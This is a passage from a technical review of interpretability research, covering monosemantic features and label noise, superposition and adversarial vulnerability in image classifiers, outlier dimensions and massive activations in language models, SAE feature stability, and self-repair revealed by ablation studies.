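Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found in *Beyond Interpretability* that more monosemantic features made classifiers more robust, which seems to conflict with the results on corrupted images. They trained ResNet-18 without labels to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. They then compared its ordinary features with two kinds that were more monosemantic. One kind came from an SAE trained on the finished network, and the other came from a network whose output features could never be negative, which makes them sparse and mostly active for a single class.

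They replaced some of the training labels in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with random wrong ones and kept the test labels correct. They then trained a linear classifier on each frozen set of features.

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

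With clean labels, accuracy was nearly equal. With 90% wrong labels, the monosemantic features were 11.5 and 13.7 points ahead.

A classifier can learn from such bad labels because the mistakes are spread out. Of the training images that really show a boathouse, 10% have the right label, while each of the other 99 labels appears on only about 0.9%. A classifier that learns the overall pattern can therefore recover the right label, but one that memorises individual examples will learn mostly mistakes.

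Other experiments also suggest that monosemantic features reduce memorisation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the labelled images, once normally and once with the non-negative constraint. The constrained network did worse on the training images but 3.9 points better on new ones.

They also looked at which features the classifiers used after training on 90% wrong labels. For boathouses, the class with the highest accuracy, the classifiers relied most on a feature whose top images all had the same label. Accuracy was lowest for jeans, where they relied most on a feature that mixed several classes.

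### The toy model

To explain the advantage, Zhang and colleagues used a toy model based on Elhage and colleagues' model. Each input has 40 concepts, and the correct label is the concept with the largest value. A representation with 20 dimensions can either store 20 concepts separately and drop the rest, or store more than 20 with overlap. The overlapping version did better on clean data, but the separate version did better when the labels or inputs were noisy.

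Their mathematical argument uses only two concepts, x₁ and x₂, and a single dimension. The monosemantic feature is x₁, and the polysemantic one is x₁ − x₂. They measure how well a feature separates the two classes by

J = |μ₀ − μ₁| / (σ₀σ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the feature's averages in the two classes and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations. With clean labels, J is higher for the polysemantic feature, which makes sense because the label depends on both concepts. Wrong labels lower J for both features, but they lower it by a larger proportion for the polysemantic one. Once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic feature has the higher J.

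This is weaker support than it seems. The polysemantic feature loses more because it initially separated the classes better, and the further apart two classes are, the more each mislabelled example widens the class it is assigned to. The crossover also depends on the units, since doubling every value of a feature halves J but doesn't affect a linear classifier.

The polysemantic feature can still give the right answer if fewer than half the labels are wrong, because most examples with a positive x₁ − x₂ then have the correct label, as do most with a negative one. With enough data, a classifier would learn to use the sign of x₁ − x₂, which is always right unless the two concepts are equal. Excluding those ties, x₁ alone is right at most about 76% of the time in this model. Limited data and memorisation probably explain the real results better than J does.

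Features can also be monosemantic without being concentrated. For example, each of the ten features in readout B could respond to only one concept. Zhang and colleagues varied how monosemantic the features were, not how evenly a classifier spread its weight over them, so their results don't show that concentration protects a network.

### Can the two studies be reconciled?

The studies may have reached different results because they varied and damaged different things. Leavitt and Morcos changed how selective each unit was for one class and damaged the test images, while Zhang and colleagues changed how monosemantic features were and damaged the training labels. Perhaps distinct features help a classifier ignore bad labels, and pooling many units helps it recognize foggy images.

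Both distinctions are only partly valid. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on noisy images. The monosemantic features did better in this test too, and their advantage grew with the noise. The study's monosemanticity score also resembles class selectivity, because it takes the images that activate a feature and measures the share belonging to the most common class among them.

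The remaining explanations are conjecture. One is that the effect of selectivity depends on the layer. Leavitt and Morcos regularised every convolutional layer, while Zhang and colleagues constrained only the final features. Ranadive and colleagues found that selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last group of layers, so selectivity might be harmful early in a network and useful near the output. Regularising only the last layers and testing on the same corrupted images would check this fairly directly.

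Another possible explanation is that sparse features filter out weak noise. Both monosemantic methods set small values to zero, so a slight disturbance from earlier layers may never reach the classifier. If so, the protection should disappear when noise enters after the zeroing step.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) adds noise directly to an SAE's features and measures certified accuracy, the share of images whose label is correct and provably stays correct under any change up to a certain size. With equal noise in every feature, certified accuracy fell to 0% by a standard deviation of 0.5. With noise that followed the variation in real representations, it was still 63.8%. The equal noise switched on concepts that were weak or absent in the image, and a sparse dictionary has thousands of inactive entries that such noise can switch on.

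### Superposition and adversarial attacks

Most of the newer work is about superposition rather than selectivity. When features overlap, an attacker can change one feature by slightly changing many others. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's readout by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although each change contributes only 0.01. Someone attacking a concentrated network might therefore have one obvious target and many indirect ways to change it.

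Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the models generally became easier to attack, though their vulnerability dipped where they arranged features in opposite pairs. Training the models on attacks reduced superposition, so superposition and vulnerability each affected the other.

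Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is less direct. They trained SAEs on versions of ResNet18 that had different amounts of adversarial training, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They interpret this as less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis. But Leavitt and Morcos cite work in which adversarial training reduced the rank of representations, so that they varied along fewer directions, and that alone could make them easier to reconstruct. The better evidence is that PGD attacks raised the average number of active SAE features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks work by changing many features at once.

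*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training makes a model drop the features that are easiest to disturb, which leaves fewer to fit into the model. In one test with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the weak ones at all four sparsity levels. However, the strong features were 30 times larger, so a mistake on one could add up to 900 times as much squared error, and the test was bound to favour dropping the weak ones.

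In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability. They built a simple task in which they could recalculate the true label after any change to the input. All 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes separate. When it had too few, attacks succeeded and closely followed the pattern predicted from the overlaps.

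Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models) with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made one of these networks mistake a truck for a car also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", because of how the class directions overlapped. When the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual pattern was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, but ordinary attacks on such networks can still succeed. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

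This seems to contradict the earlier account, in which more dimensions made networks easier to attack. The two may be compatible, since Leavitt and Morcos found their effect mainly in early layers, while Stevinson and colleagues studied the layer just before the output. The newer correlations also measure how closely attacks follow the overlaps, not how often they succeed.

Bereska and colleagues found that robust networks don't always have less superposition. They trained networks on attacks and calculated the effective number of SAE features. This number rose to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features, while late layers gained up to four times as many.

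Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that protect it from attacks, while one that is short of capacity has to discard fragile features. This could explain why Gorton and Lewis saw signs of less superposition in ResNet18, since their version had to distinguish 1,000 classes. But some results don't fit this proposal. Moderate attacks during training sometimes increased the number of features when stronger attacks reduced it, and Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for this.

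Overlap might even protect a network. In *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) argue that overlap lets a network store several detectors for the same concept, so if damage to the image disables one, the network can use another and keep the same output. They propose a measure of how much the internal computation shifts while the prediction stays the same, and another, called feature dispersion, of how widely the shift spreads. Their short workshop paper gives few experimental details, so their argument is more a hypothesis than a finding. If it is right, slight damage to the input can make an explanation inaccurate without changing the prediction. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes testing for this in language models by attacking the text and checking whether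 an SAE's features still match the text's concepts.

### Removing units and corrupting images together

How well a sparse network withstands damage depends on how it became sparse as well as how sparse it is. *SAFE* (2025) compares pruning methods by testing the networks on wrong labels, ordinary corruption and adversarial attacks. Its own method looks for flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The resulting networks withstood all three kinds of damage better than networks from another pruning method.

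The most direct link between ablation and damaged images comes from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*. They measured how much each unit in the first stage of ResNet-18 changed when they corrupted an image, relative to the change in the image itself. They then set either the more stable or the less stable half of these units to zero and trained a new linear readout on clean images. Across 15 types of corruption, accuracy fell less from clean to corrupted images when they kept the more stable half.

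Both networks had lost the same number of units, so the difference came from which units remained. Because Yang and colleagues retrained the readout, the comparison doesn't show which units the original network relied on.

They also developed a training method based on this result. It keeps the most stable units and replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of the stable ones. In ResNet-50, this lowered a standard measure of error on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 76.7 to 72.4, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. The method narrows the range of patterns that the units detect and adds more variants of each, so the improvement could come from stability, dilution or both.

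## Whether the features that matter most are the ones people can understand

The argument that concentration makes a network easier to interpret assumes that people can understand the features that most influence its output. The news classifiers gave some reason to doubt this assumption, since the concepts in HI-Concept matched the topics much less closely than those in the less concentrated CB-LLM. Large language models are a harder test. Researchers have found a few components in them that are easy to locate and often indispensable, and have since worked out a fair amount about what these components do.

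### Outlier dimensions and common words

BERT depends heavily on two outlier dimensions whose activations seem to reflect how common a word is. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through the model and found that tokens' activations in these dimensions correlated with their frequency in the training data much more strongly than activations in random dimensions did. They found a similar pattern in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

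The outlier dimensions also affect BERT's attention. Many of its attention heads focus on punctuation and on special tokens that mark the start and end of the text. In an example that Puccetti and colleagues plotted, this pattern vanished when they set the outliers to zero. Without the outliers, BERT also used common tokens more often and rare ones less often when filling in missing words.

But word frequency can't be the whole explanation. An image transformer, which has no vocabulary, also had two outlier dimensions, and removing both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. In BERT, one of the two outlier dimensions tracks word frequency most closely in the middle layers, where removing it also does the most damage. The other tracks frequency most closely in the early layers, but removing it does the most damage in the late ones.

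Newer models have outlier dimensions too. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for dimensions in the last layer that had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text samples. Pythia-12B had 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing 36 random dimensions made almost no difference.

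They then kept only the 36 outliers and set everything else to zero. Pythia still predicted 4.7% of the tokens correctly, but it used only 195 different tokens, and about 30% of its predictions were "the". The outliers seem to push the model towards common words by default, and the other dimensions override them when the context calls for a rarer word.

Removing the outliers had the opposite effect in BERT, making common words more likely. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of model and defined outliers differently. The pattern also didn't hold for two of the eight newer models they tested, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, which lost less than half a point of accuracy without their outliers.

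People can understand a dimension that makes common words more likely, so the assumption doesn't fail outright here. But the same explanation applies to almost every prediction. Learning that 36 dimensions made "the" more likely doesn't do much to explain why a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

### Massive activations

We can learn even less about individual predictions from massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* as single activations that are at least 100 in size and roughly 1,000 times the typical value in their layer. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations they plotted for a short text were massive. These appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They were in different dimensions from the outliers that affect most tokens.

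When the researchers set these four activations to zero, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing the activations with their average values from other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model needs these activations to perform well, but it hardly uses any information they contain about the text.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of them.

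| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Massive activations set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The last column is the same as the first in every row, so the activations act as constants in all six models. Zeroing them damages some models far more than others, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse.

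A constant feature can supply most of a score without helping to explain the prediction. Suppose readout B's ten features are 1 for dogs and 0 for other animals. We add an eleventh feature with a weight of 1 and a constant value of 20, and raise the threshold from 5 to 25 to compensate. Dogs now score 30 and other animals score 20. The new feature supplies two-thirds of a dog's score, and setting it to zero puts every dog below the threshold. But because its value is the same for every image, it doesn't help anyone predict which images the readout will label "dog".

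Language models probably need such constants because of how attention works. The weights an attention head gives to the tokens must add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Massive activations attract that attention to a token such as the first one, which then adds nearly the same vector to every token's result. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), massive activations disappeared from GPT-2 when researchers trained it with a built-in constant for this purpose. Owen and colleagues report that the same remedy doesn't work in every model.

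*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single layer in each model. After that layer, the affected token's activations point in nearly the same direction whatever the text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one fixed input channel controls whether massive activations appear.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) call the vectors that result from massive activations "implicit parameters", because they behave like part of the model rather than a response to the text. The researchers could suppress massive activations by changing how the model normalises its activations, without making it worse at language modelling. A model trained with different normalisation therefore doesn't need massive activations, even though an already trained model may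 be unable to work without them.

### Easy features take up more space than hard ones

Researchers often look for dominant features by measuring which directions account for most of the variation in a layer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that this method can favour features that are easy to compute over equally important ones that are harder to compute.

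In the simplest experiment, they trained a four-layer network to give two answers about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was the value of one particular input. The hard answer was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network learned to give both answers perfectly on new lists, but the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output than the hard one did.

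Lampinen and colleagues then simplified this layer by keeping only its top principal components. Two components were enough for the network to give the easy answer perfectly, but its hard answers were no better than chance until the researchers kept at least four.

For example, suppose the easy feature is +10 or −10 along one direction, and the hard feature is +1 or −1 along another. Their variances are 100 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 99% of the total. The network can still use the hard feature just as reliably by giving it ten times the weight. If we keep only the dominant direction, we preserve 99% of the variance but lose the hard feature completely. Someone who studied only that direction would conclude that the network copies one input, and would miss the calculation involving the other four.

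The researchers also checked that the network used both features. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answer without changing the easy one, unless the shift was very large. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller shift than flipping the easy one, as we would expect if the hard feature takes up less space.

Part of the bias comes from the order in which the network learns the features. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Another part comes from the many ways a network can represent a hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern in the four relevant inputs, not just the final answer, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

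Rare features also took up less space than common ones of equal difficulty, which makes it harder to find behaviours that a model seldom shows. But the bias toward easier features can reverse. Some image networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn.

These results are evidence against measuring importance by variance, but not against measuring it by ablation. In the invented example, removing either direction reduces one of the answers to chance, so ablation would rank the two features equally. But researchers often choose which features to ablate from an SAE's dictionary, and SAEs learn by reducing squared error. Omitting the hard feature would add only 1 to that error, compared with 100 for the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues warn that SAEs may therefore miss features that are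 important to the network. Features missing from the dictionary won't appear in any ranking of its contents.

### Selective features in GPT-2

A feature with an obvious meaning may not matter much. In *From Correlation to Cause*, removing fifteen name features from GPT-2 barely hurt the model. Those features explained 30.7% of the variance in the model's activity at the point where it chooses a name, while the full SAE explained 99.7%.

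Lampinen and colleagues found that variance is a poor guide to importance, so the two-thirds of the variance that the interpreted features leave unexplained need not be two-thirds of the computation. It could concern the place or the object mentioned in the sentence, which don't affect the answer. Each of the fifteen features also responds mainly to one name, so only a few should be strongly active on any prompt, which limits how much variance they can explain. The most active feature on each prompt explained only 25% of the variance.

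The study also compared how selective ten of the features were with how much they affected the output. The selectivity ratio is a feature's average activation when its name is the right answer, divided by its average when that name is the wrong answer. The last column shows how much removing the feature narrowed the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names.

| Feature's name | Selectivity ratio | Effect of removal |
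|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The two most selective features had the smallest effects, and across all ten features the correlation between selectivity and effect size was −0.56. With ten features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that selective features matter less, but better evidence that we can't use selectivity to find the important ones.

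The ratio also exaggerates small differences. If two features both average 40 when their name is the right answer, the one with a ratio of 320 averages about 0.1 when its name is a wrong answer, and the one with a ratio of 20 averages 2, so both distinguish the two cases very clearly.

A feature's meaning can also stay the same while its importance changes. When the study reworded the prompts, all ten features still responded strongly to their names, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the feature that responds to "Sid", the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

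The study proposes that SAE features fall into three regimes:

- **Clean causal.** The feature is selective, and removing it changes the model's behaviour a lot. The example given is a single direction that controls whether chat models refuse requests.
- **Selective but inert.** The feature responds to a recognisable concept, but removing it has no effect, because the model gets the information from somewhere else or doesn't use it.
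- **Intermediate.** Removing the feature has the expected effect, but only a small one, because the feature is one of many contributors.

The argument for concentration is strongest in the clean causal regime. The name features are in the intermediate regime, which, according to the study, is probably typical of large language models on tasks they can solve in several ways. This generalization is a guess based on one small model, one type of sentence and an SAE with only 1,024 features.

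### Features that recur across training runs

Better evidence for the assumption comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the same features each time. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as found again if another SAE had one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%.

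Stable features mattered more. Removing a random set of them damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features because those are active less often.

Stable features were also easier to describe. In an automated test, written descriptions predicted when a feature was active better for stable features than for unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of spelling, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

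This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's results. When they ranked GPT-2 features, few of the top ones recurred until they excluded those aligned with one dominant direction. But Gerasimov and colleagues sampled features at random, so they would rarely have drawn such extreme cases. Together, the studies suggest that important features are usually reproducible, except for a few at the very top that mostly reflect massive activations.

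A feature can have a good description and still be meaningless. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still score well on the description test, but very few were stable. Checking whether a feature recurs could therefore help researchers reject plausible descriptions of meaningless features.

Unstable features aren't simply noise, either. Individual ones rarely reappeared, but different runs placed them in much the same region of activation space. Similarly, two people can describe the same flat surface using different pairs of perpendicular axes. The researchers built an artificial dataset from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary ones reappeared almost every time, and the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. In such cases it may make more sense to interpret the whole plane than any single feature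 in it.

The number of stable features also depends on the SAE. A basic ReLU version had only 0.3% unstable features at a similar level of sparsity, but it explained less of the variance in GPT-2's activations (83%, compared with 89% for the main version).

### When one concept needs many features

The features an SAE finds may not match the concepts people have in mind. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this using artificial sentences with known differences in voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in two language models.

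Most features responded to only one of the concepts, which makes them easier to interpret, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe for a concept kept improving noticeably as it was given more features, up to at least ten. Someone who looked only at the top feature for "positive sentiment" would understand that feature correctly but see only part of how the model represents sentiment.

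Ten is still a manageable number, so the larger problem may be what happens when researchers change a feature. Mueller and colleagues increased the feature with the highest attribution score for each concept, a technique called steering. This strengthened the intended concept but also changed others. For one type of SAE on the smaller model, the effect on the intended concept averaged only 0.30 times the combined effect on all the unrelated ones.

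That figure sounds worse than it is, because it adds up the effects on seven to nine unrelated categories, such as "past tense" and "science". Each typically changed somewhat less than half as much as the intended concept. The researchers also set each feature to five times its highest normal value, which may cause side effects that the feature doesn't have in ordinary use.

The side effects were at least predictable. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Features can therefore act independently of each other even when each one doesn't control only one concept.

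Ordinary probes, trained on labelled examples, identified the four concepts much better than SAEs did. Even the probes got worse when two concepts often occurred together in the training data, usually once the correlation passed 0.5. If most of the science sentences are positive, for example, a method can easily detect one concept in place of the other.

### Limiting the assumption to task-specific features

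The assumption is more plausible if it covers only features that help a model choose between possible answers in a particular task. That would exclude massive activations, because replacing a constant with its average value changes nothing. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation to find their circuits in sparse models, so those circuits could not include a component that merely supplied a constant. The bracket-counting circuit they found is probably the best example of a few task-specific features that people could understand well enough to predict the model's mistakes.

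Fine-tuning can also make an outlier dimension task-specific. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small language models on five tasks with two possible answers each. For each model and task, they took the dimension with the highest variance and classified texts by whether its value was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, this one-dimension method classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.69% accuracy, compared with 91.77% for the whole model.

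Using only the most variable dimension worked less well in some of the other models. Across the five tasks, BERT averaged 83.58% with the full model and 69.43% with that dimension alone. But on one task where that dimension did badly, a less prominent outlier dimension came within 1% of BERT's full performance, so the most variable dimension isn't always the most informative.

Rudman and colleagues fitted a new threshold to each dimension, so their results show that the answer is available there, but not that the model relies on it. Such a dimension also explains only so much. One that is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones is practically the model's answer, so finding it doesn't show which words led to that answer or whether the model would handle sarcasm.

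Limiting the assumption in this way means researchers have to check it for every task. It would also become circular if they counted a feature as task-specific only after finding a meaning for it. To avoid that, they could use mean or resample ablation to rank features by their effect on the choice between answers, before anyone looks at what the features respond to. They could then describe some features from the top and bottom of the ranking in the same way, and compare how well the descriptions predict each feature's behaviour on new inputs. If the assumption is right, the descriptions of the top features should be at least as accurate as those of the bottom features.

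## Whether ablation can locate information when other parts compensate

Suppose one component adds 5 points to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 3, so together they add 2. If we remove the first component, the second stops subtracting. The score falls by only 2 points, although the component we removed was adding 5.

The component directly adds 5 to the score, so its direct effect is 5. Removing it lowers the score by 2 once later components have adjusted, so its total effect is 2. Ablation normally measures the total effect. If later components make up for most of a loss, which researchers call self-repair, an important feature can look unimportant and a concentrated network can look distributed.

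### Backup heads in GPT-2

The first clear case came from studying how GPT-2 completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the choice of name to a circuit of 26 attention heads. At the end of the circuit, three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues checked for other heads doing the same job by removing all three name movers at once. They used mean ablation, with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed any clue about which name to choose. The margin between the scores of the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. Four had behaved much like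 name movers before the removal, while the other four had followed various patterns.

A circuit without the backups can match the intact model but behave differently from it when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed testing a circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behave alike. Even with the backups included, their own circuit failed the hardest version of this test. A search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's margin differ from the model's by up to 87% of the original margin.

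Some of the compensation comes from weaker suppression rather than from backup heads. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied two heads that lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. When the name movers are ablated, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right answer's score less. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops.

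In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups compensate for the loss of the three name movers. Removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs to prevent this compensation, the margin fell by another 0.57.

They also prove that examining each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method that used only the intact model.

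Removing heads one at a time would miss these backups, just as removing single neurons did not reveal that the two small Llama models collapse when all four critical neurons are removed together. But the backups were already partly active, contributing 0.57 to the margin before anything was removed.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. They gave it 1,209 prompts that it could complete only by recalling a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced the activations of whole layers with activations from 15 other prompts, a method called resample ablation, and compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect.

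For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though later layers also lose the removed layer's output. In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

They also found that late MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention) tend to lower the score of the model's top answer. These layers lowered it less when the attention layers supporting that answer were removed. In the middle of the network, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost score, so an ablation there would show only about 30% of the removed layer's direct contribution.

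Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups develop because of dropout. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks components by accident and so favors networks that still work when this happens.

They warn against treating a small drop under ablation as evidence that a component is unimportant, and say this applies to an earlier study by Morcos and colleagues. The caution seems fair, but self-repair in language models doesn't show that the image classifiers in that study also compensated.

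### Noisy repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow tasks, and the Chinchilla study removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while the models read ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

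Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, in which case the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single, simple explanation, and they identified two partial ones.

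The first is normalisation. Before producing its scores, a language model divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything that remains gets scaled up. If only the normalisation responds,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

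Suppose the right token's score is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 lost by removing the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

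This kind of repair may do little to protect the answer, because normalisation also scales up the scores of rival tokens. If the right token led its closest rival by 3 and the head raised only the right token's score, ablating the head might cut the lead to 2.5. Rescaling would then raise it to 2.55, restoring only a tenth of the lost margin.

The second explanation involves "anti-erasure" neurons, which partly cancel a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed, like the subtracting component in the opening example. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. On more than 40% of tokens, one neuron out of the 11,008 in Llama-7B's last layer made up for at least 10% of the tested head's effect. But the neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

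Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is a manageable problem for researchers looking for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out when repair hides part of their effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

### Opposition before any ablation

The suppression heads and anti-erasure neurons were already opposing other components before any ablation, and such opposition may be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream during normal use. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse the previous layer's contribution. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The correction also grew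 roughly in proportion to the contribution it was correcting.

GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the original backup heads. But it suggests that self-repair may occur because ablation removes something later components were already counteracting, rather than because those components react to the damage.

### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu developed this idea by varying how much of the signal they removed. A standard ablation tests only one level of damage, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when the signal is weak from one that steadily opposes the signal. Across several levels, the first should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough, while the second's opposition should ease in proportion to the signal removed.

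They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Suppose a unit has activation a on one prompt and a′ on its partner. The midpoint m and the contrast D are

m = (a + a′) / 2  D = a′ − a

and setting the unit to a value v gives the dose

dose = 2(m − v) / D

If the activations are 6 and 2, then m = 4 and D = −4. Leaving the unit at 6, as in the intact model, gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, because 4 favours neither answer. Setting it to 2, its value on the partner prompt, gives a dose of −1, a full swap. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0) / −4 = −2, which overshoots the full swap.

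The same replacement can have the opposite effect on the partner prompt:

| Value given to the unit | Dose when its normal activation is 6 | Dose when its normal activation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal activation | 1 | 1 |
| The midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Its activation on the partner prompt | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

On the second prompt, a low activation is evidence for the right answer, so setting the unit to zero exaggerates that evidence instead of removing it.

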